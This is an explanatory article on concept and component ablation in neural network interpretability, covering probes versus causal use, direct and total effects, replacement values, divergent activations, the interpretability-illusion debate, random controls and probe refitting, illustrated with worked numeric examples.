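# Ablating learned concepts to test what a model depends on

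## What does ablating a concept mean, and what is it meant to show?

Ablation means overwriting or subtracting part of a neural network's internal activity while it runs and observing how its output changes. Researchers call this ablating a concept when the removed activity seems to represent something nameable, such as the tense of a verb, the truth of a statement or a bed in a photograph. They do it to find out whether the network depends on that concept. For example, a model that sorts true statements from false ones might rely on something like truth or on wording that tends to accompany it, and researchers often cannot tell which from its answers alone.

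In machine learning, "ablation study" can also mean rebuilding a system without one of its components and comparing the scores. When researchers ablate a concept, the network has already been trained, and it can't relearn anything unless they add more training as a separate step.

### The parts of a network

A network's weights are numbers set by training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, for each input.

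Most of the recent experiments concern transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, describe what happens next as a running sum, the residual stream. At each layer an attention block reads the stream and adds its output, and then an MLP block does the same:

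x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention block has several attention heads. For each token, a head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, takes a weighted mix of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons detects a pattern in the stream and adds back a fixed vector, scaled by how well the pattern fits.

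After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. Many experiments track only the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one.

Each block in a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the attention heads and MLP layers added. This makes ablation look simple, since it removes one term from the sum. But the model rescales the stream before using it, so the contributions to the logits add up exactly only if we hold the scale constant.

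### What researchers delete

The simplest target is a component, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. Its location in the network is known, so researchers can ablate it without first deciding what it represents. But a concept may not be confined to one component. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly perpendicular.

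To delete a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation h that lies along it. For a direction v of length one, this leaves h − (h·v)v. Removing one direction may not remove the whole concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to find the concept, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained, repeating this until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. In BERT, an early Google language model whose vectors have 768 numbers, this meant removing 36 directions for the starts of phrases and 264 for coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on).

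A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, offers a finer target. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where feature i has a direction dᵢ and, on each input, an activation strength fᵢ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for deleting a set of features, which subtracts the sum of their fᵢdᵢ from the activation h before the model continues running. This removes only the part of h that the autoencoder assigns to those features and leaves anything else that lies along the same directions.

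Some image classifiers store example parts, called prototypes, and explicitly compare each new image to them. Deleting a prototype means removing its comparison from the decision. Because designers build prototypes into the model, researchers don't have to search for them.

Ablating any target means replacing its value with something else, such as zero, an average, or the value from another input, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

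### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers have to find a concept before they can delete it. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. But as *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) points out, the probe is not part of the model's own computation, and its success doesn't show whether any later part of the model uses the same information.

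*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe can detect information that a model doesn't need for its task. The study trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense from the resulting sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on models whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy was only 60 to 63% on models that started from random ones.

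Elazar and colleagues went further and removed the readable information. They compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions, and measured the percentage of cases in which BERT still produced the right word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest-label guess | Words right, intact | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
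| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |

A probe can accurately identify where phrases start from BERT's representations, but BERT performs just as well when that information is removed. Its performance does drop when part-of-speech information is removed. Across the six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance, although six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

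The phrase figures come from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to produce. When it had to guess a hidden word, removing information about phrase starts had a small effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. The deletion also came just before the output, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

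Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap within a single probe. Their probe read truth from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other half, the shared features flipped 12% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also affected the answers, but less strongly.

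The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used a linear method that could recover a concept's parent category in all four models it studied. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing the directions the method had found often had little effect on the model's word predictions.

### Two inferences and their history

If ablating a concept changes a model's behaviour, researchers infer that the model depends on the concept, and if not, that it doesn't. Elazar and colleagues state both inferences but are more cautious about the second, saying that when removal has little or no influence, one can argue that the property is not a significant factor in how the model does the task.

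Inferring what a part does from the effects of removing it is much older than neural networks. In the late eighteenth century, the physician Franz Gall proposed that faculties such as language sit in particular regions of the brain and that one could read them from bumps on the skull. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested this by removing parts of animals' brains. Without the cerebellum, an animal lost its coordination and balance, and without the cerebrum, it lost movement and judgement. Small cuts produced no specific deficit, so Flourens concluded that mental functions are spread diffusely over the whole cerebrum. The review *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* attributes the lack of specific deficits to surgical instruments too crude for precise lesions. If that is right, Flourens was wrong to infer from it that mental functions are diffuse.

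Neuropsychologists infer what a brain region does from what people lose when it is damaged. In 1861 Paul Broca tied speech to one part of the left frontal lobe after finding damage there in a patient nicknamed "Tan", after the only sound he could make. *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates' parietal lobe* retells the case. In the twentieth century Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus and some tissue around it. Neuropsychologists came to prefer stricter evidence, which *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, calls a double dissociation. In this pattern, damage in one place impairs function A and spares B, while damage in another place impairs B and spares A. This is stronger evidence than a single lesion that impairs only A, because A might just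 be more fragile than B.

Lesions were long the gold standard for showing that a brain region is necessary for a function. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) recounts how this standard was undermined by degeneracy, the fact that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour. If a second system can produce the behaviour, damage to the first may cause no deficit, and some functions may have no necessary region at all.

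Researchers adopted the method for image-recognition networks in the 2010s. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) held single units at a fixed value and measured how much performance fell. They found that class-selective units, which respond mainly to one kind of image, mattered no more than others. In one set of networks, the more selective units mattered less (a rank correlation of −0.43, which came mostly from the early layers). They warned that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

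In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise and looked at each class separately. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they deleted a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points, so the two groups' findings are consistent. Someone who measured only the average would have missed the effect on bedrooms, which shows that the second inference can fail merely because someone measured the wrong behaviour.

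Researchers studying language models first used attention patterns to judge which heads and words mattered. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they turned to deleting heads once it became clear that the patterns were not a reliable guide.

### Three senses of dependence

Saying that a model depends on a concept can mean at least three things. The concept may be used, meaning it contributed to this output; necessary, meaning the output fails without it; or irreplaceable, meaning no refitting or retraining restores the output without it. Each claim is stronger than the one before, so evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

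Even a very small model can use a concept without needing it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read from the residual stream how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Deleting the directions for depth and distance barely changed accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. Further interventions, on the signals that determine where attention goes, showed that the depth and distance directions help to compute the link to the matching opener. The model apparently uses these directions but doesn't need them to close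 brackets accurately.

Redundancy has the same effect. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) borrowed an approach from neuroscience and deleted units in a small network that reads handwritten digits, first one at a time and then in pairs. Deleting some pairs did more harm than the two single deletions added together. In one case, the network misread more than half of the images of one digit only when both units were gone, so it needed at least one of the two to read those images correctly.

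The same study shows that part of a network can be necessary but still replaceable through retraining. In VGG-19, a much larger image network, Meyes and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the filters in one important layer, retrained the network, and repeated the process until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. A filter is a unit that detects the same small pattern anywhere in the image. Each deletion did serious damage, but retraining brought the network back to within 4 points of its original top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's top five.

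Use is the relevant sense of dependence for explaining a particular answer. But making sure that a model cannot do something, even after further training, requires something close to irreplaceability, which an ordinary ablation does not test for.

### Direct and total effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measure the effect of a single deletion in two ways, using a distinction from the theory of causation. The direct effect is the change in output when one part is deleted and every other part keeps the activity it had in the intact run. The total effect is the change in output when the rest of the network can respond.

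Suppose three parts, A, B and C, contribute 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 to a logit difference of 2.5, and someone deletes A.

| | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| A deleted, B and C held fixed | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A deleted, B and C free to respond | 0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

With B and C held fixed, the difference falls from 2.5 to 0.5, a direct effect of −2.0. If B and C then change and together add 0.8, the difference becomes 1.3 and the total effect is −1.2. The table splits the 0.8 arbitrarily, with B contributing more to the right answer and C counting less against it.

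An ordinary ablation deletes something and lets the rest of the model run, so it measures the total effect. Reading −1.2 as A's contribution to the original answer therefore underestimates that contribution by 0.8. The right answer still leads by 1.3 after the ablation, so A was not necessary for getting it right, although it contributed more than any other part. Neither number measures what retraining could restore.

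The direct effect is not the same as use either, because a part can affect the output entirely through later parts. Its direct effect is then zero, though its total effect may be large. McGrath and colleagues saw roughly this in the early layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. A part that acts at an earlier token cannot directly affect the next-word prediction, because its influence must first pass through an attention head.

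McGrath and colleagues measured the total and direct effects of ablating each layer of their model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect deleting a layer to also disrupt the later layers that rely on it. Later layers offset part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a part is unimportant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) still treat self-repair as a standing threat to conclusions drawn from ablations.

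## When behaviour changes, was the concept the cause or the damage?

Self-repair can make the effect of an ablation too small. The opposite error is to conclude that the model needed a concept because its behaviour changed after the ablation, when the ablation itself did the harm. Every ablation replaces one value with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the current input "deletion" and the harm from the new value "spoofing". The new value can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or put them in a state they never reached in training. Only the effect of deletion is relevant to whether the model needed what it lost.

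### Choosing a replacement value

Let A(x) be the activity of some part of the network on input x. The common ablation methods differ in what they replace A(x) with. The last column compares them on a test that Li and Janson ran on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect (median part) |
|---|---|---|
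| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over a set of reference inputs | 33.0% |
| Resample | A(X′), the value from a randomly drawn input X′ | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), the value from an edited copy π(x) of the same input | 88.9% |
| Optimal | a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))] | 100% |

In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's output, M(X; a) is its output with the part set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are.

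*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a variation around it, A(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both. μ carries no information about the particular input, but later layers were trained with it present and may fail without it. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x).

Resampling replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), so a head that normally passes on a name now passes on the wrong name. Mean ablation avoids this, but the average of many normal values may be a value that no input produces. The average also preserves whatever the reference inputs have in common, so an average over English sentences still contains anything the ablated part contributes to marking text as English.

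Counterfactual ablation changes only what differs between the input and an edited copy, such as the names in a sentence. This keeps the damage small, but someone has to design a suitable copy for every input, and for open-ended behaviour there may be no obvious choice.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as the fairest test of what a model can do without a part. It replaces the part's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No random replacement drawn independently of the input can do better, because its average loss is an average over the losses of the individual values it might draw, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of them. In practice, researchers have to search for the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

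The test in the table used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, who is the person mentioned only once. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation. Replacing the component's output with a different constant would therefore have avoided almost nine-tenths of zero ablation's effect, even though that constant carries no more information about the input than zero does.

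Optimal ablation can understate how much a task depends on a part. It replaces the part's output with a constant fitted to that task, so the constant can supply whatever all the task's inputs require. A small effect then means that the task doesn't need the part's information about each particular input, but the part might still contribute something fixed that the task needs.

### When the choice reverses the finding

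In a small test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, one attention head appeared to drive an SAE feature under zero-ablation but not under mean-ablation. The feature is in layer 12 and responds when a word or phrase repeats. Zero-ablating the head, which is in the same layer, cut the feature's activity by 57%, while mean-ablating it raised the activity by 7%.

The two results can both be correct. Perhaps the feature depends on the head's usual output level but not on how that output varies from input to input. In that case, the head does not signal to later layers that a word has repeated, although the first result seemed to show that it did. The test covered one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. Ablating a different head lowered a different feature by about 30% under both methods, so some findings hold under either method.

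*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports another result that holds across ablation methods. When GPT-2 small recalls facts, its first MLP layer ranks as the most important part under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with values from other inputs, although the size of the effect varies.

The replacement value matters more when researchers replace most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the parts that a transformer needs for a given prediction. When the study replaced only those parts, the three common replacement values gave results within seven points of one another. When it replaced everything else instead, the model made the same prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros did the least damage there but the most for a typical single part in Li and Janson's test, so researchers can't assume that any one method is the cautious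 choice.

*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation anyway, because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation and then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation, on the grounds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Repeating the experiments this way takes little extra work, and it would have caught the problem in the Gemma test.

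### Activations the network never produces

A replacement can be abnormal even if every number in it is normal. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and natural inputs produce points within a circle of radius r. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first number from the first input with the second number from the second input gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

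One paper defines an edited activation as divergent when it falls outside the set of activations that natural inputs of the intended class produce. It examines how common divergence is with three editing methods: adding the difference between two class averages, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and swapping activity along learned directions. It measures the least total movement needed to turn the cloud of natural activations into the cloud of edited ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations.

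Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. An edit is also harmless for many purposes if later layers use only the sign of a number and the edit changes only its size.

The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but become active after the edit. Grant and colleagues built a small network that has one. It takes four numbers, passes them to three units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and adds up the outputs. If the sum is above zero, the network predicts class A. The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive for the natural inputs, so the unit stays inactive on them.

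| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference of class averages | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
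| First A with h₃ set to zero | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Average of the two As | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fifth row, adding the difference between the class averages turns a B into an A, but the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural A ever activates. The change therefore doesn't show that the network normally uses this difference to tell the classes apart, though a researcher would probably conclude that it does.

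The last two rows apply the same weights to two ablations. The third number is 1 for every natural input, so it carries no information about the class, and mean-ablating it changes nothing. Zero-ablating it activates the hidden unit and raises the score of an A fivefold. But the network does not classify the average of its two A activations as an A, so replacing an A's activity with that average would change the answer, even though the average comes only from A's.

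An edit can also do damage that shows up only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation still gives the intended answer in some contexts but switches to a third class in others. Those contexts alone would never cause that switch. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. Ruling them out would mean testing every context, which isn't feasible.

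Their remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. During the search, they penalize the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data, training on the penalty alone lowered divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% either way. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

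Grant and colleagues say that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The remedy is also harder to apply to ablation, because it needs natural examples of the state the edit is meant to produce. Such examples exist for a swap from past to present tense, but there may be none for deleting tense altogether if every sentence the model has read has a tense.

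### A direction that works without being used

The most disputed case of a hidden pathway concerns activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from a run on one input into a run on another. To patch along a single direction v, they change the activation h to h + (p′ − p)v, where p is the amount of v in the run being patched and p′ is the amount in the run being copied from. Even if the output changes as though the input had changed, v may still not be where the model stores the relevant information.

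Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can be an illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

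We can run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second patch changes the output because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second is connected to the output. The third unit, which actually does the copying, stays at 1.

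Ablation has the same weakness. Subtracting the diagonal direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is −1 + 1 = 0. Deleting the third unit also gives 0, so the outputs alone can't show which of these two directions the network uses. Makelov and colleagues note that their reasoning also applies to subtraction.

They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on the same task of naming the recipient. An optimiser searched the hidden activity of the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had changed places. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but by 13.5% without the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, by 8%. By contrast, patching along a direction from the residual stream reduced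 the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the typical answer, and by 127.5% without the part that the relevant later heads cannot read.

An MLP has many directions that could produce such illusions. In this model, the MLP has 3,072 hidden values but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found directions with even larger effects after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

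*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the "illusion" label and the evidence for it. They apply the test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees does the copying. Patching along what remains gives 1.8 where it should give 5, so only 20% of the effect survives and the test rejects the true direction.

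That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, gives an output of 5, and the true direction passes. But the diagonal direction then passes too, because only one line in this tiny network affects the output. Either way, the copying network is no evidence that the test can separate true directions from illusory ones.

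Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several parts of the model contribute to the answer and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. The search in that experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only produce one particular answer.

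The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, patching a learned direction produced the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the positions of the names. Makelov and colleagues concede that redrawing the axes in the copying network can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. Calling a direction illusory in a real model therefore assumes that heads and MLP layers are the right units of explanation.

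An edit along a direction can change behaviour in the expected way even though the edited part contributes nothing in normal operation, so the change doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses that part. The best evidence that this happened in GPT-2 is that patching the whole MLP didn't help and that the edit also worked with random weights. Two real signals that cancel out in the MLP would explain the first result but not the second. This error is most likely with directions that an optimiser has selected for their effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which everything written earlier at that position has to pass through, and checking any direction by other means as well.

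### Matched random controls

If behaviour changes only because the network was disturbed, deleting random directions or parts should do similar harm. Researchers test this by comparing the effects of random deletions with those of deleting the concept, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT.

A control ablation needs to match more than the number of directions deleted. A random direction in a space of d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, so as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out, deleting one mainly measures how many dimensions the space has. Networks also tend to be more active along learned directions than along random ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction accounted for 1.63 to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of activations, and random directions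 for 0.049 to 0.259% on average. Deleting the learned direction therefore removes many times more activity and could do more harm for that reason alone.

The solution is to match the energy, or size, of the change. For each token, researchers compute the length of the vector that the real ablation subtracts, then subtract a vector of the same length along a random direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. Removing the model's vision-language direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, compared with −1.9 ± 3.6 for 20 matched random directions, none of which had an effect nearly as large. For sets of SAE features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also matches the size of what it removes, as well as the number of features.

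An energy-matched control is no longer strictly a deletion. The activation usually contains little of the random direction, so subtracting that much pushes it well past zero on the other side. This makes the control a stern one for size, but the network may simply be insensitive to the random direction. *SteerCheck* (2026), which concerns steering (adding a direction to change behaviour), therefore uses three kinds of random direction:

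- directions drawn from the whole space, which preserve only the size of the edit;
- directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, which the network is more likely to use;
- directions built from the same pairs of examples as the real one, but with the sign of each pair randomised, which breaks the link to the concept.

Directions of the third kind may by chance still resemble the real one, and then the control will understate how specific the effect is.

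*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a control that scales each random direction until it disrupts the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while these controls and the study's simpler ones produced shifts near zero. This control would also be the natural choice for ablation, because two edits of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

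As a control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) runs the same ablation on a model whose candidate direction had failed validation. If behaviour changed there too, the ablation would be causing generic damage.

If adding a direction changes behaviour more than adding a random direction of equal length, this supports the claim that the model uses the direction, but not that the model needs it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for Chinese to a Qwen model raised the share of Chinese characters in its output to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random direction of equal length. Ablating the language direction at a late layer cut the share from 0.890 to 0.176. The paper interprets this drop as the model falling back on English, and does not conclude that language identity strictly requires the direction.

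For components, the equivalent control is a random set of heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zero-ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a task that involves copying a repeated sequence of words. Huang picked the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, to avoid counting heads that ranked highly by chance. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen five.

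Huang also found a mistake that no control of this kind would explain. Some existing code was meant to zero a single head, but it acted after the attention block had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed part of every head's output. Its results had almost no correlation with those of the correct method (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

### Tests on untrained networks

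Comparing the chosen direction with a random one can show that it is special within a given network, but not that the same search would have failed in a network that had learned nothing. A method that tries thousands of directions and keeps the best will usually find one that beats a random direction, whatever the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe on a version of BERT with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It also collects cases in which methods that intervene on a network, including circuit searches, produced plausible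 explanations of random networks.

As a remedy, the paper proposes rerunning the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

For ablation, a fully random network is often too easy a comparison because it can't do the task, so a deletion has no behaviour to destroy. The paper also suggests randomising a single block, which can leave much of the behaviour intact. Makelov and colleagues ran a test of this kind with random MLP weights and showed that their search could succeed in a layer that had learned nothing. Other options are to shuffle the labels, which tests whether the link to the concept matters, or to use a partly trained copy of the model, which tests whether the finding depends on later training.

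### Damage to unrelated behaviour

Even a deletion that passes all of these controls may remove more than the target concept, because concepts often share components and their directions can overlap. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that removing the direction for one behaviour also shifted unrelated decisions, in ways that varied by model. Researchers therefore need to measure behaviour that should not depend on the concept, just as neuropsychologists look for functions that a lesion spares.

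Huang's five heads clearly mattered more than random heads for copying, but four of them were in the first two layers, where damage might affect almost any task. Huang therefore compared their effect on copying with their effect on simple addition. The difference was 0.139, larger than the average of 0.011 for random heads, but random heads produced differences that large often enough that it could be chance (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274), so the heads may simply be important for tasks in general.

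The comparison task has to be one where a change can show up in the results. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so its accuracy could not fall, and Huang had to use log-probabilities to detect any effect. A task the model performs well would have better tested whether the ablation left its other abilities intact. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, ablating the chosen heads did affect copying more than addition, by a margin that ablating random heads almost never produced.

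## Did the deletion remove the concept at all?

A deletion can also leave the concept in a form that later layers can use. In that case, unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model can work without the concept. A large change is ambiguous too, since it may only mean that the model relied on the particular form that researchers deleted.

### Deleting a probe's direction

A linear probe consists of a list of weights w and a constant b. Researchers fit both so that the score h·w + b is positive for activations h where the concept is present and negative where it is absent. With more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and the highest score wins. To delete what a two-class probe reads, researchers scale w to length one and project it out of h, as they would any other direction:

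h′ = h − (h·w)w

Because w·w = 1, the new activation has h′·w = h·w − h·w = 0. The probe now gives every input the same score, b, and can no longer tell the classes apart. But a different probe might still be able to distinguish them.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a network writes a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use only the first number, so that w = (1, 0). Projecting w out leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number. The model fails at its task if later layers read the first number and is unaffected if they read the second, but the label is still there in both cases. A probe that weighted the two numbers equally would have found the direction (1, 1)/√2, and projecting that out leaves (0, 0). But a probe is trained only to predict the label, so it may not find every copy.

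The obvious check is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang did this with small four-layer networks of five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each design learned three tasks with four random seeds, which makes 60 runs:

- **Parity:** say whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far.
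- **Permutations:** track the combined result of a series of shuffles of three objects, which has six possible values.
- **Bracket depth:** count the brackets that are currently open, up to ten.

After Jiang deleted the first probe's direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's in 58 of the 60 runs. On bracket depth, the deletion reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe predicted the depth as accurately as before. Deleting all the directions that a multi-class probe used didn't remove the information either.

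In these tasks, the probe detects the same thing that the model has to output, so we know the model needs it. Yet on parity and permutations, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0 to 4.9%. It would be wrong to conclude from these small drops that the model didn't depend on the concept. In a separate comparison with energy-matched controls, the paper reports drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the set-up.

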